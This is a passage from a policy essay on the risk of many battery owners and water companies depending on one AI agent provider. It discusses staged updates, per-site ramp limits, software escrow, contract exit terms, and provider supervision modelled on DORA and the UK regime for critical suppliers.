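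A second provider is hard to justify for an agent that only saves electricity, because €125,000 would pay for more than two months of lost savings every year. It makes more sense for batteries, because if the 80 owners split their business evenly between two providers with separate software, one bad update could move only 2,000 MW from idle. Splitting 40 pumping stations between two agents would be much less attractive, since each agent would change the pressure in pipes that the other was trying to control.

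The provider could stagger an update by installing it on four batteries for a week, then on 20, and then on the rest. The first four could move only 200 MW from idle, but a fault that appears only when the clocks change would go unnoticed through all three stages. The battery sites therefore need their own limits. If each site's controller limited the agent to changing output by 5 MW a minute, the wrong instruction would take ten minutes to move 4,000 MW, giving slower reserves and control-room staff time to respond. The owners would lose some income from fast trading, and reserve batteries that respond automatically to the grid's frequency would need an exemption.

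With escrow, an independent company holds a copy of the software and releases it to customers if the provider fails. A hosted agent's program is of little use alone, so the copy must also include the trained model, the scores, the data from the operator's network and instructions for running it all. If the agent retrains every night, the copy has to be recent. If the agent relies on another company's general model, the copy will normally exclude that model. A water company without AI specialists should also arrange for an engineering firm to take over running the agent, and have that firm start it from the stored copy once a year.

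Exit terms can require the provider to give a year's notice before ending the service, help the water company move to a competitor, and warn it if the provider may lose its own model supplier. Many contracts excuse a supplier that can't deliver because of a government order, so the water company should at least have the right to stop paying and leave if such an order lasts more than, say, 30 days.

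### Should regulators supervise providers directly?

Banks had a similar problem before energy and water companies did. Many relied on the same few cloud companies, and each bank's regulator could see only that bank's contracts.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to keep a register of their technology contracts and make it available to the authorities. The EU's financial supervisors can use these registers to identify critical suppliers, and in November 2025 they named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these suppliers, demand documents from them and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

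DORA's supervisors cannot force a supplier to follow their recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to suspend or stop their use of the supplier. That threat is hard to carry out if the banks have no other supplier to switch to.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set rules for those suppliers, direct them and investigate them. A critical supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, report major incidents and plan for the end of its services. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet named any suppliers as critical. Under both systems, banks remain responsible for their own services.

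There is a good case for something similar in energy. No battery owner can remove the danger in the example by managing its own 50 MW well, but one authority could examine the provider's updates on behalf of all 80 owners. NIS2 does not fill this gap, because its size threshold could exclude a small company that controls 4,000 MW.

There are serious arguments against supervising providers as finance does. Supervision costs money, which providers would pass on to utilities and their customers, and the burden might drive out small providers and leave the market more concentrated. Operators might also treat an official inspection as a guarantee and test less themselves. Few energy or water regulators employ people who can examine a learned controller. Unlike a limit at each battery, an annual inspection cannot stop an instruction that takes effect in seconds.

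The case is weaker for water. Most water networks are separate, so a failure in one does not spread through the pipes to another. But water companies lend each other tankers and staff in an emergency, and this help would run out if one provider's update stopped 25 companies on the same night.

A sensible first step would be a confidential register of contracts in both sectors, because nobody can know how many providers need supervising until the contracts are added up. In the meantime, regulators could require limits at each battery site. Direct supervision could then begin with providers that control enough power to affect the whole grid, such as 1,500 MW, which is half the loss that the reserves were traditionally sized to cover. The provider in the example would reach that threshold with its thirtieth battery.
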